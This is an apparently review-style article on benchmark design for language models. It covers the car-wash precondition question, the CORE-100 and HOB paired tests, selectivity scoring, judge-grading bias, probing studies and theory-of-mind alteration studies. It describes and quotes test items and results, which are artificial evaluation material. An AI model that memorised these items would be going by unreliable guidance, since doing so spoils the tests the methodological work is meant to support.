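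Others may have assumed that the car was already at the car wash. The question never states where the car is, and a listener who takes the question as sincere might reason that somebody who had to bring the car along would have no reason to ask. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports the complaint that the prompt gives too little information, and adds that a model can hardly be expected to guess the intent behind a deliberately unclear question. The panel's results cannot show how many people reasoned this way, because respondents had no "depends" option and nowhere to explain their answers.

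"Walk" is still wrong even though a minority of the panel chose it, because walking leaves the dirty car at home, but the minority's answers affect how to interpret a model's error. A model that answers "walk" has either made the same mistake as more than a quarter of the panel or adopted a reading that some of them may share.

Adding that the car is in the driveway would make the wording unambiguous, but it would also point to the very fact the model is supposed to supply. A builder can try both wordings on people and keep the short one only if they read it as intended. The car-wash scenario seems to have failed this kind of test in CORE-100, since one of the 15 candidates that failed after a rewrite has the identifier A1-001, which HOB uses for the car wash.

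### What strict agreement discards

Requiring four raters in five to agree removes bad items, but it also removes real exceptions that are uncertain or little known. Li and colleagues excluded a scenario about taking a fracture to an urgent-care clinic because many clinics treat simple fractures, and another about watch batteries because many jewelry stores replace them. A third depended on a post office's appointment rule for passports, which raters ignored in every wording because they did not know about it. People need advice in cases like these, and a model that warned them to phone ahead would be giving good advice.

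The losses are also uneven. Scenario identifiers in CORE-100 appear to encode the cue and the family of precondition. If so, 12 of the 24 recorded exclusions belong to the scope family, which concerns what a service offers, and only one belongs to the presence family. This makes sense because services vary from shop to shop, while whether a car is at the car wash has a definite answer. A strict filter can therefore distort the balance that the grid of cues and preconditions was supposed to provide, and it may also remove unforeseen kinds of exception.

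A pair without an agreed answer cannot show that a model made an error. If a model sends someone with a broken wrist to the urgent-care clinic and half of the raters would do the same, marking the answer wrong shows only that the test's author disagreed. CORE-100 tests whether a choice changes when one fact changes, so it needs a clear right answer both before and after the edit. Questions about uncertain preconditions need another format, in which a model can recommend calling first or give a probability.

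This reply justifies leaving contested pairs out of the score, but not treating the remaining pairs as a sample of everyday exceptions. CORE-100's release includes the ratings and the record of all 141 candidates, so others can study the rejected ones. Raters who work in a post office might have agreed on an answer to the passport scenario. Li and colleagues did not use experts, and they warn against using the remaining medical or legal items as professional guidance.

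### Natural wording and a changed threshold

The original plan for CORE-100 required a mean naturalness of at least 4.0. This minimum would have excluded every scenario that met all the other conditions, and even the Active texts averaged only 3.96 in the first round. Li and colleagues lowered the minimum to 3.0 and logged the change with their reason.

Lowering a threshold after seeing data is usually suspect, because builders could choose the value that gives the results they want. Here they looked only at the ratings, and they fixed the inclusion rule before any model answered a question. They froze the finished scenarios in three waves of 54, 28 and 18, and recorded a hash of each wave before any model answered it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. The hashes show that nobody adjusted a scenario after seeing how models answered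 it, but they don't show whether results on the first wave influenced the drafting of later ones. The log also records a design pilot with 20 scenarios, 17 of which ended up in the test. Li and colleagues repeated their main comparison without those 17, and again with the first wave alone, and reached the same conclusion both times.

The lower threshold hides a difference in naturalness within pairs. Removed versions averaged 3.56, 3.40 and 3.29 in the three rounds, while Active versions averaged 3.96, 3.99 and 4.18. This is probably because a question loses its point when the precondition no longer matters. Few people would ask what to do about a roof box that is already in the garage. A pair can meet every limit on length and similarity even though one version sounds stranger than the other, and a model might treat the stranger one as a trick question. Builders should compare naturalness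 within each pair as well as setting a minimum.

### Filters that select for failure

Language models can do the checking more cheaply. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* describes SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 questions about impossible plans, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Experts wrote the first examples and a model generated more. Three model-based checkers then assessed whether the impossibility remained after the rewriting, whether a model could answer without addressing it, and whether the question sounded natural. The final items averaged 4.0 out of 5 for naturalness even though they contain an average of six distracting numbers, so that checker may be more lenient than a person.

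SaliTrap also keeps only items that made a model fail. If a model noticed the problem in a naturally worded question, the program rewrote the question to hide it better. This is a sensible way to collect hard questions, but it also collects mislabelled ones, because a model that correctly answers a mislabelled item appears to have failed. Suppose that 10% of candidates have a wrong label and every model "fails" them, while models fail 30% of the valid ones. Mislabelled items then make up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 27%, of the failures.

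All 12 models in the evaluation failed the same 207 SaliTrap items. Without human answers to these items, nobody can tell how many are hard and how many are faulty. The paper presents the test as a way to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use, and the selection of items would make such estimates unreliable anyway.

### Grading each version on its own terms

Grading CORE-100 takes little judgment because responses should begin with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and a simple parser reads the letter. Depending on the model, 99.3% to 100% of responses followed this format. Tests with free-form answers usually need a language model as the judge, and builders often give the judge a note on what the item tests.

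Li and colleagues measured the effect of such a note. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses twice, using 12 responses that the parser had already read for each combination of ten models and four versions. One set of instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. The other also contained a description of the scenario, which was the same for all its versions and included the precondition as it applied in the Active version, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle.

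With the neutral instructions, the judge's grades matched the parser's on all 480 responses. With the shared description, they matched on all 360 responses to the Active, Explicit and SalienceControl versions, but on only 25 of the 120 responses to the Removed version. The judge marked 95 of the 96 correct Removed answers as wrong, along with all 24 incorrect ones. A test graded this way would have reported an accuracy of about 1% on Removed items instead of the true 80%, and the tested models would have wrongly appeared to be applying preconditions where they are irrelevant.

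HOB's own judge, Qwen3-32B, had better instructions, since the note for a Removed item stated that the precondition no longer applied. Even so, two people who regraded 300 free-form responses agreed with the judge less often on Removed items (87% and 75%) than on the others (89% to 97%). The neutral instructions produced a perfect score, but on the easy task of comparing a letter with an answer key. For free-form advice, a builder should have people regrade a sample and report their agreement with the judge separately for Active and Removed versions, because an overall figure can hide failure on one version. In the shared-description trial, overall agreement was 80%, but the grader was perfect on three versions and useless on the fourth.

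## Scoring pairs to see whether an answer depends on the precondition

Once every answer has a reliable grade, the simplest score is accuracy on Active items, which most reports on the car-wash question use. A high score is ambiguous, because a model that always answers "drive" gets full marks.

Some right answers do seem to have little to do with the car. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question twenty times with a long instruction prompt of the kind companies use in their products. It recommended driving six times. A search for phrases saying that the car has to be at the car wash matched only two of those six answers, along with five of the fourteen that did not recommend driving. The counts are rough because a phrase search misses some paraphrases, but they suggest that the model can recommend driving without mentioning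 the precondition and can mention it without recommending driving.

### Selectivity and the two errors

Li and colleagues score each Active item together with its Removed version. Let *p*_A be the share of answers to Active versions that choose the precondition-respecting action, and *p*_R the share of answers to Removed versions that choose the same action. In the car-wash pair, *p*_A is how often the model says to drive when the errand is a wash, and *p*_R is how often it says to drive when the errand is a gift card. Selectivity is the difference:

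*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R.

A model that always answers "drive" has *p*_A = *p*_R = 1 and a selectivity of 0. A model that always answers "walk" also scores 0, and one that picks between the two at random scores 0 on average. Only a model that answers "drive" for every wash and "walk" for every gift card scores 1.

The two ways of losing selectivity have their own names. Under-activation, 1 − *p*_A, is how often the model misses the precondition where it bears on the choice. Over-activation is simply *p*_R, or how often the model applies the precondition where it does not bear. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two versions:

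SBA = [*p*_A + (1 − *p*_R)] / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2.

SBA ranks models exactly as *S* does, but on the more familiar scale where ignoring the precondition scores 0.5. Subtracting it from Active accuracy shows how far the simpler score misleads:

*p*_A − SBA = *p*_A − (1 + *p*_A − *p*_R) / 2 = [*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A)] / 2 = (over-activation − under-activation) / 2.

Active accuracy therefore flatters any model that over-activates more than it under-activates. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on every Active item and on 0.816 of Removed ones. GPT-5.4 was right on 0.916 and 0.694. The identity gives

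Claude Opus 4.6: (0.184 − 0.000) / 2 = 0.092, and 1.000 − 0.908 = 0.092;

GPT-5.4: (0.306 − 0.084) / 2 = 0.111, and 0.916 − 0.805 = 0.111.

These inputs are rounded to three decimals. Rounding GPT-5.4's figures to two decimals (0.92 and 0.31) gives a gap of 0.115, so a gap recomputed from a summary table may differ slightly.

Selectivity is closely related to contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. For pairs, *S* equals the share with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. Hardly any model gets both wrong, since it would have to recommend walking to the car wash and driving to buy the gift card, so the two measures are nearly equal. The advantage of selectivity is that it splits into two errors with different remedies.

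It also partly corrects for memorised answers. A model that has learned from the internet that the answer to car-wash questions is "drive" will probably also answer "drive" to the gift card question, which raises *p*_R along with *p*_A.

SBA gives both errors equal weight, although one can do much more harm than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash without the car can't get it washed, while someone who drives 50 meters for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. In other scenarios the two errors may be closer in harm, or the second may be worse. A builder who cares about the consequences of advice should report the two errors separately, because two models with the same selectivity can do very different amounts of harm.

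### Varying the distance

A single pair compares two points. To see how the precondition and the misleading cue combine, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash over 14 values from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. They used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read directly. After each question they added the word "Final:" and computed

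*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They averaged five phrasings at each distance. A model that reasons correctly should have a negative score for the car wash at every distance, and the distance should make no difference. For coffee, the score should start positive and fall as the trip gets longer.

| Model | *s* at 10 m, car wash | *s* at 10 m, coffee | Driving first favoured, car wash | Driving first favoured, coffee |
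|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

The errand clearly affects the answer. At 10 meters, Qwen3.5-27B's odds in favour of walking are about 450 to 1 for coffee and 11 to 1 for the car wash. But needing the car there only shifts the curve towards driving, by 2.0 to 10.1 units on average, and does not flatten it. The two curves have similar shapes in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Variants with a gas station and a tire shop gave similar results, with no correlation below 0.80.

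Correlation ignores a curve's height and steepness, so a high correlation is not in itself an error. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at distances of 10 meters and above, although its curve still followed the one for coffee. In two further sweeps, the curve usually shifted enough to give the right answer throughout. At every price, five of six models rejected a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, and at every distance, four of six declined to carry a heavy purchase home.

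Li and colleagues drew no such conclusion from two other sweeps. In one, they described a gas station as more and more suited to fixing a tire, ending with "a full-service gas station with a car care center". Such a place may well fix tires, so the gold label had changed. Anyone who varies a cue over a wide range should check whether the correct answer is the same at both ends.

They also replaced each part of the question to measure how much it matters. Changing the distance to 100 kilometers moved the score 4 to 38 times as much as changing the errand to buying a coffee. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 19. They treat the ratios only as a rough ranking, but even that seems too strong when one replacement is as extreme as 100 kilometers.

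The sweeps measure what a model would say if it had to answer at once, which poorly predicts what it says after writing out its reasons. Qwen3.5-27B preferred walking in all six phrasings of the 100-meter car-wash question, yet it was right on 78% of HOB's presence items, where it could write freely. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six phrasings but was right on only 32% of those items, the second-lowest of 14 models. The sweeps are good evidence that the effects of distance and errand add together in these models, but they only weakly indicate which model gives better advice.

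### Results by kind of precondition

HOB has the widest coverage of the three experiments. It has 142 Active scenarios in Li and colleagues' grid of cues and preconditions, and every model answered each scenario ten times. Li and colleagues use HOB only to show how widespread the problem is, because its edits are loose and its grader had access to the precondition. CORE-100 has fewer scenarios but much tighter pairs. The table averages over the 14 models tested on HOB and the ten tested on CORE-100.

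| Family | HOB, Active accuracy | CORE-100, Active accuracy | CORE-100, over-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedural | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

In both tests, the models were especially weak on presence, the requirement that an object be at the destination. Only 16 of CORE-100's scenarios test presence, but the models scored about 25 percentage points lower on them than on the other families of scenarios (95% confidence interval: 17 to 33 points), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on their car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

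The near-perfect Active scores for scope and procedural items on CORE-100 are probably too high. HOB kept the kind of contested item that CORE-100's raters removed, so some answers marked wrong on HOB in these two families may be reasonable disagreements.

Over-activation, by contrast, is between 19% and 28% in every family, with no clear difference between presence and the rest. With only Active items, the models would appear to have nearly mastered opening hours and valid documents, and the test would not show that they apply such requirements in more than a quarter of the cases where they don't matter.

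### Ten models and the human raters

Each model answered every CORE-100 prompt seven times in July 2026. The last three columns of the table classify the 100 scenarios by the model's most frequent choice in each version. "Over" means the model chose the precondition-respecting action in both versions, and "under" means it chose the tempting action in both.

| | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* | Both right | Over | Under |
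|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 71 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 64 | 26 | 10 |
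| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 66 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 41 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – | – | – |

Over-activation exceeds under-activation in all ten models, so Active accuracy overstates every model's performance. The models also rank differently on selectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on Active items and fourth on selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 beats Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on Active items but falls behind both when the Removed versions are also scored. However, these three models differ little in selectivity, and 100 scenarios are too few to settle their order.

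DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as selective as the raters. That comparison favours the raters because their own answers helped to select the scenarios. Four more models are within about seven points of the raters.

Most of the mistakes recur when the prompt is repeated. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95.0% of the prompts correctly all seven times, and its average accuracy over all prompts was 95.2%, so it must have been wrong nearly every time on almost all of the remaining prompts. Taking the majority answer over repeated runs would not help.

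GPT-5.4's misses are also concentrated. All its errors on Active items were in the presence family, where it got only 47% of those items right, and they account for its whole under-activation of 0.084. Llama 4 Scout got 28% of the Active presence items right, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right.

Results on the Explicit versions, which state the precondition, confirm that the models can use it when it is given. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause of the same length, stating the precondition raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points, GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 and Qwen3-32B's by 11. The other models, which had missed fewer preconditions to begin with, gained at most seven points. Stating the precondition cannot fix over-activation, in which a model acts on a precondition that is irrelevant.

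### Prompts that seem to help

If a test has only Active items, a prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere will look like a fix. Several reported fixes have been tested only this way. Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by telling it to work through the situation, task, action and result before answering. Supplying facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%, and doing both raised it to 95%. Each figure comes from 20 tries at one question whose answer is always "drive", so we can't tell from them whether the same prompt would also make the model tell people to drive to fetch a gift card.

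The effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 tries when the four-step instruction was the only one it was given. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in none of 20 tries with one and six of 20 with the other.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested three instructions on its questions about impossible plans, and all three made two models much better at spotting the impossibility. An open request to check first that the task was feasible worked best, ahead of a fixed format that required a verdict before the answer. The grading is stricter than Jo's, since a model has to name the problem and cannot pass by refusing everything. But the published comparison involves only impossible plans. One of the instructions warned that the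 question might contain an impossible premise, and a model given that warning may well object to plans that would work.

The same limitation applies to its results for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, the two best results of 12. Both models are newer than their counterparts in CORE-100. Their scores measure only under-activation, on questions selected because a model had failed them.

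Li and colleagues tested prompts on both versions of every CORE-100 scenario. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 three instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. They had specified these 12 combinations of model and prompt in advance. They corrected for the number of tests because, even if no prompt had any effect, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time.

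The one combination that passed was DeepSeek R1 with the goal broken into steps, which raised its selectivity by 0.041, a small gain for a model that was already among the best. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Many of the confidence intervals extend four points or more on either side, so the experiment could have missed small improvements, but it rules out one anywhere near as large as Jo found.

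For GPT-5.4, listing conditions raised Active accuracy by 0.004 and over-activation by 0.049. A test with only Active items would have missed the rise in over-activation, so the prompt would have looked harmless. The loss of selectivity was not significant after the correction, so this result is a better example of what unpaired scoring can hide than evidence that listing conditions does harm.

A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was absent before answering, had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues kept it separate from the other three because it hints at the contrast the test measures. DeepSeek R1's Active accuracy hardly changed, but its over-activation rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. The model apparently answered as though the resource were actually missing.

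On HOB, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of all 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten from 65.8% to 74.8%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its result looks different when the versions are scored separately.

| | Active, before | Active, after | Removed, before | Removed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 82.4% | 58.9% | 70.9% |
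| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 57.0% | 28.4% | 58.2% |

Llama got worse on the Active items, where the prompt was meant to help, and its overall gain came from the Removed items. Li and colleagues conclude that the total score made the prompt look like a fix when it had made the model worse at noticing preconditions. They are right, but a balanced score would also have favoured the prompt, because the average of the two versions rose by about ten points.

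GPT-5.4 improved on both versions, so a failure to separate them cannot explain why its gain disappeared on CORE-100. The cause could be HOB's looser edits, free-form answers, grader or stricter ten-out-of-ten rule, and Li and colleagues do not claim to know which. Together, the two tests support only the narrower conclusion that none of the three prompts produced a large gain on pairs that people had checked.

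### Looking inside two models

Stating a precondition often corrects a model's answer, which suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* offers similar evidence from cases in which four models had noticed that a plan was impossible but helped with it anyway. When asked about the impossible step on its own, each model rejected it more than 90% of the time. This is partly to be expected, because the models had already noticed the problem once.

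A 2026 companion study by three of the CORE-100 researchers looked for more direct evidence in the hidden states of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at each layer on the way to its next word. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state whether the model was reading an Active or a Removed version. At the best layer, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios not used in its training.

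Both models therefore contain the information that separates the versions. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly a model favoured the right answer (rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22). The researchers conclude that the models represent the precondition but do not reliably use it in the decision.

A probe cannot establish this alone, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore also tried activation patching, which changes the hidden state and observes the effect:

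1. They ran the Explicit version, which states the precondition, and saved the hidden state of its last token at the probe's best layer.
2. They ran the Active version and replaced its hidden state at the same place with the saved one.
3. They measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer over the tempting one had changed, in units of log-probability.

In Qwen3-14B, the average preference for the correct answer rose from 1.40 to 7.78. The same replacement in Removed versions lowered it only slightly, from 1.66 to 0.82. In GPT-OSS-20B, the preference barely changed (0.49 before, 0.42 after). So Qwen3-14B has a usable signal at that layer, while in GPT-OSS-20B the probe can read the signal but inserting it had little effect. Because the test covered only two models and one layer in each, it shows that both situations can occur but gives little evidence of how common either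 is. A replacement at several layers might have worked in GPT-OSS-20B too.

The probe may also have detected something other than "knowledge". The study calls its 100 scenarios CORE100, but it collected its model answers in May 2026, two months before Li and colleagues froze the validated CORE-100. It probably used HOB's looser pairs, because for each of the 14 models it shares with HOB, the gap between Active and Removed accuracy is within five percentage points of HOB's figure. The two versions in an HOB pair often describe quite different errands, so a probe could tell many of them apart by topic without detecting anything about the precondition.

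The study's behavioural results depend even more on the item version and the grading. The study reports that all four prompts described above lowered accuracy on Removed versions by 28 to 65 percentage points in ten models. On CORE-100, the four models that both experiments tested show no such drop. The table gives the increase in over-activation when the prompt asks for a list of conditions.

| | Companion study | CORE-100 |
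|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.351 | −0.027 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.534 | +0.036 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.447 | +0.049 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.544 | −0.013 |

The grader is the most likely cause of the companion study's large over-activation figures. The study used Qwen3-32B with a grading prompt taken from the HOB work, and HOB's grader saw a description of the hidden precondition. In the CORE-100 audit, a grader that was shown the Active version's precondition rejected nearly every correct Removed answer. Prompts that ask for conditions make models mention the precondition far more often, whether or not it matters, and such a grader could easily mistake a passing mention for the model's choice. The companion study also reports an impossible figure, a Removed accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasons at length. Until someone regrades the answers without showing the grader the precondition,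 the over-activation figures are not a reliable measure of what these prompts do.

The two experiments also give different results on which models over-activate. The companion study describes GPT-5.4 as balanced and GPT-OSS-120B as prone to missing preconditions. On CORE-100, both over-activate more than they under-activate, and GPT-5.4 has the largest imbalance of the ten models. Selectivity calculated from the companion study's accuracies is 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6. On CORE-100, GPT-5.4 again scores 0.61, but Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.82. CORE-100 is more trustworthy on this point because its pairs differ in one checked fact and a parser reads the chosen letter without using the item's content.

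## Explaining a lower score on altered items

A model can score lower on edited items than on the originals for several reasons. Many studies report only the two scores, and often conclude from the drop that the model never had the ability in question. Li and colleagues collected more evidence by having people judge both versions of every CORE-100 pair before any model answered.

| Cause | What it predicts | Control |
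|---|---|---|
| The model relied on a shortcut | It does well on new items of the original type, and its errors on altered items repeat the original's answer | Fresh originals and a count of which wrong answers it gives |
| It had memorised the originals | It also does worse on new, unaltered items | Fresh originals |
| The altered items are harder for anyone | People do worse on them too | Human scores on both versions, or altered items that people find as easy as the originals |
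| The altered items are ambiguous | People disagree about the answer, and clearer wording removes the errors | Independent raters and a reworded question |
| The difference is noise | It shrinks or disappears with more items or more runs | Confidence intervals and repeated samples |

Fresh originals are new questions written the same way as the old ones, with the usual preconditions intact. For the car-wash question, they would be questions about other errands that need the car. A model that fails them as often as it fails the altered items has a problem that the edit did not cause.

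Human scores give a rough correction for difficulty. If a model loses 15 points and people lose seven, as happened on Quoref in the human check on contrast sets, only about eight points need an explanation other than difficulty. This correction is less useful when people score near 100% on both the original and altered items, because an altered item can take them more effort without lowering their accuracy.

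Noise is the easiest cause to check. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 78 of their altered versions. Treated as two separate samples, these scores give a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 2 to 22 points. Comparing each item with its own original is more precise. If *b* of *n* pairs go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the interval for the drop is approximately

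(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 16 and *c* = 4, that is 4 to 20 points. Asking each question ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the test still has only 100 questions.

### False beliefs and the transparent bag

The longest dispute over altered items concerns theory of mind. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave models 40 new false-belief tasks. Half were stories in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and half were stories in which a person finds a mislabelled container. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside and reads the label. The model has to predict that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. In the first version of the study, GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of the tasks.

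The prediction follows the everyday rule that people believe labels. The rule applies only under certain conditions, such as when the bag is opaque and Sam can read. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) broke these conditions one at a time, and the same model nearly always gave the old answer. The table shows the probability the model gave to the wrong belief. The last column shows the average score of four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) on rewritten versions of the alterations, from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

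| Alteration | Wrong belief, 2023 model | Score, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| The person cannot read | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has said what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| The person filled and labelled the container | 87% | 88% |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
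| The mover phones the owner about the move | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | – |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, we should not say it has learned 99% of multiplication, because it evidently has no general method. This is a good argument against the claim that the model had a general grasp of belief. But it does not show what the model lacked, and the answers also changed with details unrelated to belief. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating, the model answered "popcorn" when the bag was transparent, but an accidental double space before one sentence changed the answer to "chocolate".

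In a revised version of the study, Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it does not understand transparency. He also added controls, so that each task had a false-belief story, three variants in which the person's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. Revising the stories lowered GPT-3-davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the true-belief variants lowered it to 20%. Together, the two changes lowered ChatGPT-4's score from 95% to 75%.

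Kosinski takes the older model's drop in score as a sign that it had relied partly on superficial patterns, but the stricter scoring could also have caused the drop. Without the true-belief variants, a task presumably consisted of the false-belief story and its reversal, so the variants made each task four times as long. If the new stories were as hard as the old ones and the errors were independent, a score of 60% would fall to 0.6⁴, or 13%, which is below the 20% that Kosinski found. Separate scores for the true-belief stories would help distinguish the two explanations.

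Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested whether GPT-4 fails on stories with transparent containers because it misses an inference the story leaves unstated. They took 14 such stories, added one missing inference at a time and sampled each version 20 times. GPT-4 was right on 20% of the unmodified stories. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through", or adding that anyone can see inside, made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised accuracy to between 36% and 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. A control sentence saying that she recognizes what the label says raised it only to 27%, so merely adding a sentence does not explain the rise to 90%.

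Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes its contents. The control supports this, but the sentence that helped nearly states the belief being tested, so it may have supplied the answer and not just one missing step. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with that sentence, so it must have had other difficulties.

Neither side had asked people to answer the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave them to 757 participants for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and the participants also failed on half of the alterations. The alterations were therefore not as trivial as Ullman's title suggests, but their difficulty explains only part of the drop. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models still did significantly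 worse than the participants. They also warn that altered stories can add demands such as physical reasoning, and they recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for their main set of tests, which they gave to each model in 15 separate sessions. On standard false-belief stories, models and people did almost perfectly on both old and new items, so memory of particular published stories cannot explain the models' success. On a test of understanding hints, both LLaMA2-70B and people did better on the new items, which suggests that the new items were easier.

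Another test by Strachan and colleagues shows that a model can fail a question because of its form, even when it has the ability being tested. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the model has to say whether Lisa knew that they were new. The gold label is "no", but the story never says so. GPT-4 usually answered that there was not enough information. When asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original question, but further variants suggested that it tended to say the character didn't know, whatever the story said.

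### What newer models do with the altered stories

The last column of the table shows that most of Ullman's alterations no longer cause much trouble. The rewriting matters because Ullman's original stories had been public for nearly three years, and Hu and colleagues warn that developers can raise a model's score by training it on published failures without changing how it reasons. Ullman had declined to supply a systematic generator of alterations for the same reason, and apologised to future researchers in a footnote for publishing even eight.

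The two alterations that the models still failed are weak evidence of a missing ability. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back, "enters the room" and does not know what happened. The models said that he would look on the chest. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* attributes this error to the need to picture the scene. But Ullman's version included the sentence "John looks around the room", and the rewritten one has no equivalent. A reader could reasonably think the question asks where Adu turns first, before he has seen the suitcase. There are no human scores for the new stories that could rule this reading out.

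Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, propose the transparent container as a test for explicit training, since a model trained on false-belief tasks would see false beliefs everywhere. The human failures count against using this as a test on its own. Scores on true and false beliefs together are more informative. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reproduces earlier results for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on a reworded version of ToMi:

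| Reasoning effort | False beliefs right | True beliefs right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

For these figures, selectivity is 0.28 at both low and high effort. More reasoning made the model attribute false beliefs more often, whether or not the story justified doing so. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a gain of 37 points.

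Evidence from inside the models can help show whether they just recall a familiar plot. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines two open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers gave them matched prompts about an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and a copied Python list that keeps its old values after the original changes. They then swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, from one prompt to another. Mostly the same heads affected the answer in all three settings, with a correlation of 0.87 between the patterns for beliefs and code. A signal taken from the photograph prompts changed answers about beliefs as strongly as one taken from the belief prompts.

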